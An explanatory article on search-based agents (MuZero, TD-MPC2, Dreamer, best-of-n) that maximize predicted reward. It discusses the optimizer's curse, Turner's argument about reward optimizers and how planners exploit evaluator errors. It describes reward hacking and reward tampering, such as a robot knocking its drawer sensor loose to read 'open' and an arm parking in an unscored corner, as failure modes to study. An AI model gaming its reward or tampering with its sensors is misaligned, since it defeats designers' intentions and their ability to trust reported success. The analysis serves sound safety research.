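# Planning agents and best-of-n systems that explicitly optimize predicted reward

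## Choosing actions by their predicted reward

Many AI systems choose what to do by generating several candidate actions, plans or answers, scoring each by how well it is predicted to turn out, and acting on the one with the highest score. Chess programs have worked this way for decades. Some robots do it at every step of a movement, and some chatbots draft sixteen answers to a question and show the user the one that a second model scores highest. Most of the vocabulary for describing these systems comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a numerical reward that grades its behaviour.

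Designers explicitly program a system that scores candidates and picks the best to seek a high score, whereas most trained networks have to be investigated to find out whether training produced anything like a pursuit of reward. The open questions are how closely the score tracks what the designers wanted and how searching through many candidates affects the gap between the two.

### A robot and a drawer

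Take a robot arm that has to open a drawer. At each moment the arm and the drawer are in some state (the positions of the joints, the hand and the drawer), the robot takes an action (a small movement of the hand), and a new state follows. Each step earns a reward, which is a single number. The designers might give 1 on the step when the drawer comes fully open and 0 on every other step. One attempt from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount on the later ones:

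$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 received ten steps from now counts for $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. The same reward five steps from now counts for about 0.59, so a plan that opens the drawer sooner has a higher return.

A policy is a rule or network that maps a situation to an action. A value function is a learned prediction of the total future reward from a state. For example, when a robot that is rewarded for opening a drawer has just gripped the handle, it has earned nothing yet, but the value of that state is high because an open drawer usually follows. A world model is a learned model that predicts the result of an action. Given the current positions and a pull to the left, it computes the next positions.

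"The drawer is open" is easy to program as a reward. "The drawer is open and the cupboard has no scratches" is harder, and for such goals designers often train a reward model, a learned function that predicts the reward of a state, action or answer. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, trained reward models for this very task on comparisons: a person watches two clips side by side and picks the better one. The standard rule for learning from such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, adds up the predicted rewards in each clip, $R_A$ and $R_B$, and takes the probability that the person prefers A to be

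$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}.$$

A gap of 2 in A's favour corresponds to an 88% chance that the person picks A. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The formula uses only the gap, so the network learns from comparisons which clip is better, but the zero point of its scale is arbitrary.

A verifier is a learned or programmed check of whether an answer is correct. For the drawer, it could be a few lines of code that read a position sensor at the end of the episode. For a computer program, it could be a set of tests. "Evaluator" here means any reward model, value function or verifier that ranks the candidates. The true reward is what the designers want maximized, not the score the system computes. In a simulator, researchers can often write down the true reward and compare it with the score, but for a robot in somebody's kitchen, only the score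 is available.

### Searching when it acts, or storing the choice beforehand

The robot can choose its next movement in two ways. In decision-time search, it generates and scores candidates when it needs to act, then acts on the scores. With an amortized policy, it does no search, because training has already stored good choices in the network's weights and the network turns the present state into an action in one pass. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a closely related distinction based on when an agent uses its world model. A decision-time planner uses the model to improve the action it is about to take, while a background planner uses it to improve itself when it is not interacting with the real environment.

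A search uses computation on every decision, whereas an amortized policy did most of its computation in training. Replacing the reward model inside a searching robot can change the robot's next movement. An amortized policy that learned from the old reward model acts as before until somebody retrains it, because it doesn't use a reward model to choose actions. The distinction is less clear inside a large network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent that had no explicit world model but developed a form of planning in its own computations. A system may therefore perform a search even if its code contains no search routine.

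A planner works forward from the current state. For the drawer, it might sample 256 sequences of twenty small movements, run each through the world model, and add up the rewards that the reward model predicts along the way, perhaps with a value function to estimate the reward after the twentieth step. The robot then carries out the first movement of the best sequence, observes its new state, and plans again. Engineers call this cycle model predictive control. Bakshi and Bose use a variant in which the robot executes a weighted average of the sequences, with more weight on the higher-scoring ones. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the weights favour the best sequences. *Brain-Inspired Planning* lists MuZero and PlaNet among the notable decision-time planners.

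An agent trained in imagination uses the same parts during training instead of when it acts. The world model generates whole episodes of predicted drawer-opening, a reward model or a learned reward predictor scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more common. When the robot later faces a real drawer, the policy chooses actions without the world model or the scorer. Because training maximized predicted reward, the policy may have learned behaviour that scored well only because the predictions were wrong.

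Best-of-n selection, the simplest of the three methods, draws n candidates from a starting policy, scores each, and keeps the one with the highest score. For example, a language model can generate n answers and a reward model can score them. This requires no world model because the reward model scores the finished answers. A robot can also use best-of-n to choose among n slightly different versions of its next movement. In both best-of-n and planning, the candidates that a search scores are called its proposals. The two methods differ by degree. As the temperature of Bakshi and Bose's planner approaches zero, all the weight moves to the single top-scoring plan, which is equivalent to best-of-n over plans.

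### Why the highest score is too high

Suppose that ten plans for opening the drawer are equally good, each with a true value of 0. The evaluator is right on average, but each score carries its own random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten scores then averages 1.54. The planner picks the plan with that score because its error happened to be large and positive, so the score overstates the plan's value.

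*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the worth of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints its figures for options of equal worth. The average overstatement is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.03 with four, 1.27 with six and 1.54 with ten. It keeps growing as options are added, but more slowly, and the same calculation gives about 2.5 for a hundred options.

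The result does not depend on bell-shaped errors or equal plans. Ben-Haim gives a proof in two steps. Write $\mu_i$ for the true value of plan i and $V_i$ for its score, let $w$ be the plan with the highest score, and let $b$ be the plan that is really best. Then

$$V_w - \mu_w \;\ge\; V_w - \mu_b \;\ge\; V_b - \mu_b.$$

The first inequality holds because no plan has a higher true value than $b$, and the second holds because no plan has a higher score than $w$. If the scores are right on average, the last term averages zero, so the first term, the amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true value, averages zero or more.

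The size of the overstatement depends on the plans. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the planner picks the right one 73% of the time and the average overstatement falls from 0.85 to 0.54. (The original article gave 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* the article, traced that figure to an error in their simulation. The corrected overstatement shrinks much more slowly as the options move apart.) Shared errors also reduce the overstatement. Suppose two equally good plans are each scored too high or too low by the same amount, with even odds. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high in 75% of cases, so the winner's score is too high on average. If the two errors always match, the winner's score is too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average overstatement is zero.

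With ten equally good plans, the robot loses nothing by picking the one with the luckiest score. It can lose when another decision depends on that score. Suppose the robot can also stop and call a person, and the designers know this option is worth 1 on the same scale, which makes it better than any of the ten plans. The chance that at least one plan scores above 1 is about 82%, and each time that happens the robot tries the drawer instead of calling.

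Smith and Winkler propose treating each score as noisy evidence and combining it with a prior estimate of what plans of this sort are worth. If the true values and the errors both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and plans are worth 0 on average, the correction halves every score. Ben-Haim questions where a designer would get these distributions in practice. The correction also leaves the order of the plans unchanged in this example, so the robot gets a more accurate forecast but still picks the same plan. The ranking changes only when the evaluator's scores are noisier for some plans than for others.

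### Noise, systematic error and tampering

The ten-plan example contains only noise, meaning errors unrelated to the content of the plan. Noise inflates the winning score and makes the choice less reliable, but it does not steer the robot towards any particular kind of bad plan, and averaging several independent scores for the same plan reduces it. An error common to all candidates does not affect the choice, because a reward model that rates everything 3 points too high still ranks the plans in the same order. In Bakshi and Bose's analysis, the effect of the error depends on how much it varies from one proposal to the next.

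A systematic error depends on some feature of the plan. Suppose the reward model's training data never showed the hand in the far corner of the workspace, the model rates that corner 5 points too high, and one proposal in a hundred ends there. A planner that draws ten proposals has about a 10% chance of including such a plan. With a hundred proposals the chance is 63%, and with five hundred it is over 99%. Once included, a plan with a 5-point bonus nearly always wins, so a larger search makes this failure close to certain. Scoring the plan again does not help, because the same network produces the same error. Something much like this happened in Bakshi and Bose's simulations, where the arm parked in an unvisited corner while the drawer stayed shut. Researchers call the general pattern over-optimization, which means searching so hard that the score keeps rising while the true reward falls.

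The mistake can also be in the world model, which may predict that the drawer slides open when the hand only brushes it. Choosing a plan because the world model wrongly predicts that it will go well is called model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if one policy ranks above another in the model but below it in the real environment. The paper compares this to an earlier definition of reward hacking, which has the same form but uses two reward functions in place of the world model and the real environment. A world model with large errors can therefore still be safe to plan in if they never reverse a ranking, though even a small error that does so makes it exploitable.

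Reward tampering means influencing the process that produces the reward instead of doing the task. Suppose the reward comes from the drawer's position sensor, and one plan has the arm knock the sensor loose so that it reads "open" from then on. The world model may predict this accurately, and the robot would in fact receive the reward. More and better data, the usual remedy for prediction errors, therefore does not prevent tampering, and a more accurate world model makes the tampering plan easier to find. The system's choice depends on whether it scores the predicted future by the reading the broken sensor would give or by the standard the designers had in force when the robot made the plan.

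### How far selection moves the choice

Researchers often measure how hard a system has searched by how much selection changes the distribution of candidates. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between each outcome's probability after selection and its probability before, with each outcome weighted by its probability after selection.

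Two outcomes are enough to see it work. Let the starting policy propose "pull the handle" half the time and "push the corner" the other half. If selection leaves these odds alone, the KL divergence is 0. If pulling rises to 90%, it is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37,$$

and if the robot always pulls, it is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Now change the start, so that pushing the corner is a one-in-a-hundred proposal, and let the evaluator always favour it. The KL divergence is then $\ln 100$, about 4.6. The number gets large when selection turns something the starting policy hardly ever did into the normal behaviour, and those are often the cases on which the evaluator had little training data. It carries no information about whether the move was a good one. A perfect evaluator and a broken one can produce the same KL divergence. In best-of-n, n alone sets an upper limit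 on it, which makes n a convenient dial for the strength of the search.

### What a builder or reviewer has to judge

With one decision traced through the machinery, so that it is clear which component supplies which number, the judgments come in roughly this order:

1. Does the system maximize a score when it acts, or did reward only shape it during training?
2. Is the world model accurate enough, over the length of the plans, that a plan which looks better in it really is better?
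3. In best-of-n with a reward model, how large can n be before the true reward starts to fall?
4. If tests or a verifier pick the answer, what gets past them that should not?
5. When a plan would change the reward function or the sensors behind it, which reward function judges the result?
6. Have the reward and value predictors learned the intended goal, or something that merely coincided with it in the training data?
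7. How much does the planner exploit its evaluator on its own proposals, which may look quite unlike the data used to test the evaluator, and how should the builder limit the search?
8. Would an amortized policy be safer for this task than search, given that it may have learned from the same flawed reward?

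## Following one decision through a planning agent

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, picks each move by searching a tree of possible action sequences, using a world model it learned from experience. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) reported that it matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and set a new record across 57 Atari video games. Almost every number in its search comes from a neural network, so it is a good example of where learned quantities can enter a decision.

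AlphaZero had less to learn because a conventional program containing the rules of chess computed each next position, listed the legal moves and detected the end of the game. A single network supplied a probability for each move and a prediction of the result. AlphaZero's search could therefore misjudge a position but always applied the rules correctly. The mechanics are clear, but researchers dispute whether to call this optimizing reward.

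### MuZero's three networks

MuZero replaces the rules with learned functions. A representation network turns the recent observations into a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. A dynamics network takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward. A prediction network takes a hidden state and returns a value and a probability for each action. These probabilities are the policy prior, the network's estimate of which actions are good before any search.

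Training compares only the predicted rewards, values and action probabilities with targets. A hidden state therefore need not resemble a chessboard or a drawer, and a reviewer cannot tell what future the planner is predicting just by looking at it. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a version of MuZero that also had to reconstruct its observations. The model became slightly more accurate and MuZero's behaviour did not change qualitatively, so a builder may be able to get viewable predictions with little loss of performance.

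The rules also constrain MuZero's search less than AlphaZero's. MuZero checks move legality only at the root of the tree, which is the actual current position. Further down, it can consider illegal moves and continue past the end of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues rely on training to give illegal moves a low probability and to keep the predicted value constant after the game ends.

### A search of five simulations

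The search consists of repeated simulations. Each one starts at the root, follows actions down the tree until it reaches an action nobody has tried there, adds one new state, and sends a score back up. At every state $s$ on the way down, MuZero takes the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\left[c_1+\log\frac{\sum_b N(s,b)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right].$$

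$Q$ is the average return of the simulations that have gone through this action, $P$ is the policy prior, and $N$ counts visits. The second term is a bonus for actions that the prior favours and the search has so far neglected, and it shrinks as visits to the action accumulate. The constants are $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19652$. With so large a $c_2$ the bracket hardly moves: it is 1.25 at the start and about 1.29 after 800 simulations, the number MuZero runs per move in board games. (In Atari it runs 50.)

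Suppose the robot's hand rests loosely on the drawer handle and it has two coarse actions, "pull" and "regrip". The prior gives pull 0.6 and regrip 0.4, and the discount is 0.9. MuZero normally rescales $Q$ to lie between 0 and 1, but this example skips that step because its values are already in that range. Unvisited actions start with $Q = 0$. Ties go to the action with the larger prior, which we assume is also pull in every later state.

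| Simulation | Selection score at the root (pull / regrip) | Path | Predicted rewards on the path | Predicted value at its end | Return sent to the root | New averages (pull / regrip) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / 0 | pull | 0 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.27 / 0 |
| 2 | 0.65 / 0.50 | pull, pull | 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.22 / 0 |
| 3 | 0.57 / 0.71 | regrip | 0 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.22 / 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.65 / 1.06 | regrip, pull | 0, 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.22 / 0.77 |
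| 5 | 0.72 / 1.10 | regrip, pull, pull | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.22 / 0.81 |

In the first simulation, MuZero tries pull and adds the resulting state to the search tree, a step called expansion. The dynamics network predicts a reward of 0 for the action, and the prediction network gives the new state a value of 0.3, perhaps because a loose grip tends to slip. MuZero then sends the score back up the tree, a step called backup, and the root receives $0 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$. The second simulation goes one step deeper on the same branch and finds a worse state. By the third, the bonus for the untried action is large enough that the search tries regrip, which leads to a state worth 0.7. In the fourth, the drawer opens, for a return of $0 + 0.9 \times 1 + 0.81 \times 0 = 0.9$. The fifth simulation runs past the end of the episode, where a well-trained network predicts no further reward.

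MuZero then draws an action with probability proportional to $N^{1/T}$, where $N$ is the action's visit count (2 for pull, 3 for regrip) and $T$ is a temperature. At $T = 1$ the robot regrips 60% of the time, although the prior probability of regripping was only 40%. At $T = 0.25$ it regrips 84% of the time, and as $T$ approaches zero the probability approaches 100%.

The reward of 1 in the fourth simulation is only the dynamics network's prediction, so every number in the table would be the same even if the real drawer were locked. The search can still reduce the effect of some errors. If the value network had rated the state after the first pull at 0.9 instead of 0.3, the second and third simulations would both have gone down that branch, but the 0.2 found one step deeper would already have lowered the average from 0.81 to 0.49. This correction works only if the deeper predictions are more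 accurate than the shallow ones.

### What the search adds

MuZero also trains on its search results. Training moves the policy prior towards the visit shares, so after this search the prior for regripping would rise from 0.4 towards 0.6. Over many rounds, the prior comes to reflect much of what the search finds. The value network learns to predict the rewards MuZero received over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of later rewards. The reward prediction learns only from real rewards.

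Hamrick and colleagues measured how much search contributes to an agent's performance after training. They used eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and a small version of Go, and scored agents on a scale from 0 for an untrained policy to 100 for full MuZero. An agent that searched throughout training but acted from its prior alone in the final test reached a median of 90.3. Searching in the final test made a large difference in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a double pendulum, but little difference elsewhere. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found a larger benefit from search at various points in training on three other tasks, including the Atari game Breakout. They also found that the prior steers the search towards actions on which the world model is more accurate.

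The prior does more than save time. In another experiment, Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Unlike MuZero's search, it ignored the prior, backed up the highest value it had seen rather than an average, and chose the action with the highest score rather than going by visit count. Performance collapsed, even when the search used the real simulator, so errors in the learned dynamics cannot have been the cause. Hamrick and colleagues suspect the value function, which is probably least accurate on actions that the policy seldom takes. A search that takes the maximum over such values is badly exposed to the optimizer's curse. MuZero's averaging and its prior both reduce that exposure, so a builder who removes them to make the search more rigorous may end up with a worse agent.

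### The score of a plan

The returns in the table are all cases of one formula. Take a plan of $h$ actions. Its score is the discounted sum of the predicted rewards, plus the discounted value of the state where the plan stops:

$$\hat J_h = \hat r_0 + \gamma \hat r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{h-1}\hat r_{h-1} + \gamma^h\, \hat V(\hat s_h).$$

A hat marks a learned quantity. The starting state $\hat s_0$ comes from the network that encodes the observations. The world model computes each later state from the one before, so an early error carries into all later ones. A reward predictor supplies each $\hat r$, and a value function supplies $\hat V$. Only the discount and the actions contain no learned error. In the example, regripping scores 0.63 at depth 1, where the score comes entirely from the value function, and 0.90 at depth 2, where it comes entirely from the predicted reward.

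The horizon $h$ determines how much the planner relies on predicted rewards and how much on its value function. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 on every step forever, with a discount of 0.99, for a return of 100. With $h = 3$, the predicted rewards contribute 2.97 and the value function contributes 97. With $h = 100$, the predicted rewards contribute about 63, but the world model has to be accurate a hundred steps ahead. A planner with a short horizon mostly finds states that its value function rates highly, so the value function deserves at least as much effort in a review as the world model.

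### Planners for continuous movement

MuZero's tree search needs a list of actions to branch over. A robot arm has infinitely many possible next movements, because each is a set of real numbers, one for each joint or direction. Planners for such tasks usually sample whole action sequences instead.

The cross-entropy method does this in rounds. It draws several hundred sequences from a bell curve over actions, scores each with the world model, and keeps the best tenth or so, known as the elites. It then fits a new bell curve to the elites and draws again. After a few rounds the planner executes the first action of the resulting plan, as usual in model predictive control.

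Repeated rounds move the proposals a long way. Suppose the score rises with the force of the pull, and the first round draws forces with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best tenth then have a mean of about 1.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.41. If the second round draws from a bell curve with those values, its best tenth have a mean of about 2.5. The original bell curve would have proposed a pull that strong less than once in a hundred draws. If the evaluator overrates strong pulls, two rounds are enough to centre the proposals on them.

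PlaNet, an early agent that planned from camera images, used this method. According to *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018), it learned a transition model, a reward model and an observation model that reconstructed the images. It planned entirely in compressed internal states, called latent states, and used the observation model only for training. PlaNet had no policy or value network, so its score lacked the last term of the formula. A drawer that would open one step after the horizon therefore added nothing to a plan's score.

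Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) also samples sequences in rounds, but it weights them by score, much as Bakshi and Bose's planner does. If sequence $i$ has score $J_i$ and the temperature is $\tau$, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{J_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{J_j/\tau}}.$$

The new mean of the bell curve is the weighted average of the sequences. Take three plans with scores of 10, 9 and 5. At a temperature of 1 their weights are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. At 0.25 the top plan has 0.98 of the weight, and at 10 the three are nearly level, at 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24. (Some programs multiply the score by a constant that they also call the temperature, which reverses its meaning. It is worth checking the code before copying a setting.)

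The average of several good plans may not be a good plan. If a cup stands in front of the drawer and the two best sequences pass it on the left and on the right, their average goes through the cup, and the planner may never have scored that path. Further rounds usually settle on one side, but a system that logs only the scores of its samples still has no score for the averaged plan that the robot carried out.

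TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2024) combines MPPI with a value function and a policy. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) lists its five learned parts as an encoder, latent dynamics, a reward predictor, a value function and a policy prior. TD-MPC2 plans only three steps ahead. In each of six rounds, it scores 512 sequences, 24 of them from the policy prior, and keeps 64 elites for the weighted average. That comes to $512 \times 6 \times 3 = 9{,}216$ evaluations of the world model for one movement. It starts each search from the previous plan, shifted forward by one step, and draws the action it executes from the final bell curve.

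TD-MPC2 depends on this search far more than MuZero does in most of the tasks Hamrick and colleagues tried. When Spieler and Behnke ran TD-MPC2 with its policy alone, without the search, its average score fell from 657 to 367 on eight simulated control tasks and from 761 to 224 on eight tasks with a humanoid robot. This may be partly because TD-MPC2 does not train its policy to copy the planner. BMPC, a 2025 successor by Wang and colleagues, does train its policy this way, so the policy learns from the search results much as MuZero's prior does.

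### Dreamer searches for a policy, not an action

The Dreamer agents descend from PlaNet, but they learn in imagination and normally act without searching. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names the world model, a critic (the value function) and an actor (the policy) as the three main components.

Training alternates between the real and the imagined. The agent stores its real experience, and the world model learns from it to predict the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode continues. Dreamer then picks stored moments as starting points and lets the world model run forward from each, with the actor choosing the actions. The reward predictor labels every imagined step, and the program works backwards along the episode to compute a target for each state:

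$$R_t^\lambda = \hat r_t + \gamma\left[(1-\lambda)\,\hat V(\hat s_{t+1}) + \lambda R_{t+1}^\lambda\right].$$

The λ-return, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it, is a weighted average of plan scores at different depths. The imagined sequence "regrip, pull" scored 0.63 at depth 1 and 0.90 at depth 2, so with $\lambda = 0.95$ its λ-return is $0.05 \times 0.63 + 0.95 \times 0.90$, or about 0.89. Dreamer therefore uses the same score that a decision-time planner uses.

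Here, however, training uses the score to adjust the actor. If the critic had predicted 0.60 from the starting state, the imagined result is 0.29 higher, and training makes the actor more likely to regrip in similar states. If the result is lower than predicted, training makes the action less likely. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) describes this part of DreamerV3, the third version, and keeps it unchanged. The actor learns only from imagined episodes, while the critic learns from both imagined and stored real ones. A small bonus for randomness keeps the actor from settling on particular actions too early.

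Once trained, the actor chooses movements without computing a plan score. For example, the agent in *Latent Imagination for Parameterized Action Spaces* (2026), which is built on DreamerV3, chooses both a kind of action and the settings for it. In training, it does a small search by taking one step in the world model for every kind of action and comparing the resulting values. In use, it acts with a single pass through the network, without this search. A reviewer who finds a world model and a reward predictor in such a system's files therefore cannot conclude that the system plans when it acts.

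Dreamer 4, the latest numbered version, moves training further from real experience. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft using only 2,541 hours of recorded human play. In the first phase, the world model learned to predict the video. In the second, the agent learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards derived from events marked in the recordings. In the third, reinforcement learning trained the policy on imagined play to maximize the reward model's predictions, and the policy never received a reward from the game itself.

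In 1,000 hour-long games, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. A comparison agent, fine-tuned from a large vision-language model to imitate the players, made the pickaxe in 11%. These results came from the real game, so training on predicted reward in a predicted world evidently produced real skill.

Two of the design choices bear on over-optimization. The training objective penalizes KL divergence from the imitation policy. The policy update also uses only the sign of each surprise, so a greatly overpredicted return affects the actor no more than a slightly overpredicted one, although the critic still learns the inflated number. Hafner and colleagues' stated reason for using the sign is instead that it balances tasks with different reward scales. They did cite optimism as a concern for the world model. Half of their training data consisted of clips in which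 a player succeeded at a task, and they kept those clips out of the world model's training at this stage "to avoid optimistic generations".

A later revision of *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, compares this training method to that of large language models, which also learn first from a large amount of human data and then by reinforcement learning on text they generate themselves.

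### Putting the search back

Spieler and Behnke's Dream-MPC plans with the world model that Dreamer leaves unused at decision time. It generates five action sequences by running the policy forward in the world model. It scores each sequence, then adjusts the actions by one step along the gradient, the direction in which small changes to them raise the score fastest. The robot executes the first action of the best sequence. With a horizon of three steps, this takes 15 evaluations of the world model, compared with 9,216 for TD-MPC2. However, each evaluation also requires a gradient, and the measured time per decision on a simple task is about the same as for MPPI.

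The planner subtracts a penalty from a plan's score where an ensemble of value functions disagrees. The penalty is 0.01 times the average of the ensemble's values times their standard deviation. When the average is negative, the penalty becomes a bonus for disagreement, so it would need to be changed for tasks with negative rewards.

Adding the method to Dreamer raised the average return from 751 to 836 on a running task and from 182 to 298 on a hopping task, over three training runs each. On a third task, Acrobot, the gain was well within the noise. With BMPC's policy and world model, the method beat BMPC's own MPPI planner by about 20% on the mean normalized score over 24 tasks. With TD-MPC2's weaker policy, it improved on the policy but mostly fell short of MPPI, since choosing among five proposals works well only if the policy that makes them is already good.

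Without the gradient step, Dream-MPC is more or less best-of-five over the policy's own plans, so removing that step separates the effect of the gradient from that of selection. On a humanoid running task, the BMPC policy alone scored 458, adding selection raised the score to 496, and adding the gradient step raised it to 531. On a reaching task, the scores were 2,117, 2,362 and 4,348. On a button-pressing task, however, the policy alone succeeded every time and the full planner only two times in three, though this difference could be chance because there were only three runs per task.

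The table sets the designs side by side. "Value" means a learned value function in every row.

| Design | What it maximizes | When | Learned parts involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Predicted game result, averaged over simulations and steered by a prior | At each move; the search also trains the network | Value and policy prior; the rules are exact |
| MuZero | Predicted rewards plus end value, averaged and steered in the same way | At each move; the search also trains the networks | Encoder, dynamics, reward, value, policy prior |
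| PlaNet | Predicted rewards up to the horizon | At each decision | Encoder, dynamics, reward |
| TD-MPC2 | Plan score at depth 3 | At each decision | Encoder, dynamics, reward, value; the policy prior supplies some proposals |
| BMPC | Plan score at depth 3 | At each decision; the policy learns to copy the planner | As for TD-MPC2 |
| DreamerV3, Dreamer 4 | λ-return of imagined episodes | In training only | World model, reward and value in training; encoder and policy when acting |
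| Dream-MPC | Plan score minus a penalty for disagreement | At each decision, on top of a trained policy | Encoder, dynamics, reward, an ensemble of values; the policy supplies all proposals |

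## Judging whether a system optimizes reward when it acts

TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 both learn to predict reward, but only TD-MPC2 compares those predictions to choose its actions. Builders need to know which kind of system they have because a planner can exploit errors in its predicted reward at every decision, whereas a trained policy may never have learned to pursue predicted reward.

### Turner's argument about trained networks

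Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that a network trained by reinforcement learning will not generally make reward its main goal. He calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. One could test the drawer robot by disconnecting the position sensor from the drawer and adding a button that sets the sensor to "open". A reward optimizer would press the button and leave the drawer shut.

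The argument has four premises:

1. In training, reward sets the strength of each update to the network. An update makes the actions that led to a reward more likely in similar situations.
2. Updates strengthen whatever computations produced the behaviour. When a robot has just opened a drawer, those computations mostly concern handles and drawers, not reward.
3. When the trained network acts, it does not consult the reward. Its choice depends on the computations that training left in its weights.
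4. Training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanied the reward. If every reward came with an open drawer, a robot that pursues reward has no advantage over one that pursues open drawers.

Turner concludes that the robot will mainly pursue something like open drawers, with at most a weaker interest in reward. He compares this to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly pursue other things.

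The first premise comes from the mathematics of policy gradients, a family of training methods that adjust a policy directly. The basic update is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The advantage $A$ is how much better the result was than expected. Suppose a robot pulls or regrips with equal probability, has one adjustable number for each action, and learns at a rate of 0.5. If it pulls and the advantage is 1, the probability of pulling rises to 62%. If the advantage is 2, it rises to 73%. The network then has a stronger tendency to pull, but no record of the reward that caused it. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, describes reward in these methods as roughly a control on the learning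 rate for each state and action.

Commenters on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* object that this description omits the role of the advantage, which estimates an action's effect on the sum of future rewards. They argue that the training algorithm is therefore an attempt to maximize that sum, whatever the network ends up pursuing. One commenter adds that a sufficiently capable network could learn to adapt its behaviour to increase reward, because doing so would help it score well.

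The second premise is the weakest for language models. A network that starts from random weights has no concept of reward that an update could strengthen, but a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about rewards and graders. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he had not understood this when he wrote the argument. He now thinks training on human feedback may well strengthen thoughts about reward, and he considers this an empirical question.

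### What changes when a programmer writes the maximization

In a planner, the third premise is false. The drawer robot computes a predicted return for each of its 256 action sequences, and its next movement depends on those predictions. The first two premises may still be true of the networks inside the planner, but the conclusion no longer follows, because the program compares scores even if no network has learned to do so.

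Turner's supporting argument about exploration also does not apply to planners. A robot that has never pressed its own reward button has never been reinforced for pressing it, so training gives it no tendency to do so. But if a planner's world model predicts that an untried action leads to a high reward, the search can choose that action the first time it is available.

The fourth premise applies to the planner's reward model instead. The planner certainly pursues a high score from this model, but if in the training data the sensor reads "open" exactly when the drawer is open, the model may have learned to predict either the open drawer or the sensor reading.

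Turner also claims that nobody has used reinforcement learning to train a system that intentionally seeks to maximize reward. This claim is about what training produces. Planners maximize predicted reward because a programmer wrote them to, so they are not counterexamples, and the claim is no reassurance about them.

In a note added in September 2023, Turner limits his argument to model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE, which train a policy without a world model. In a footnote, he expects to reach similar conclusions about model-based algorithms, but says that AIXI would likely optimize reward. He does not expect this of a tree search that uses a neural network to evaluate its leaves, the positions where the search stops. He suggests that the key factor is probably how much of the computation comes from search at run time.

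AIXI is a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. It considers every computer program that could have generated its observations and rewards so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the policy with the highest weighted return:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, G(\pi, q).$$

Here $q$ runs over the programs that fit AIXI's experience, $\ell(q)$ is a program's length in bits, and $G(\pi,q)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ would earn if $q$ were the real environment. A program ten bits longer than another has about a thousandth of its weight. AIXI ranks policies only by their predicted reward up to its horizon, and it has no trained policy or learned value function.

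No computer can run AIXI, because its sum covers infinitely many programs and nobody can compute in general which of them fit its observations. In a reply on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner agreed that AIXI maximizes reward in theory, but he did not count it as an architecture anyone has produced. AIXI is still useful as a reference point because it shows what a system would look like if it chose its actions entirely by search.

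### The dispute over AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a hard case for both sides because it combines a hand-written search with a network that learned from rewards. Much of the argument about it took place in the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, where Turner holds that AlphaZero does not directly optimize its reward signal. He thinks that training a network to evaluate leaves of the search tree, then improving its judgments by search, could produce a system pursuing something that merely accompanied reward in training, such as winning or capturing pieces. He would change his mind if most of the optimization came from searching on the reward itself.

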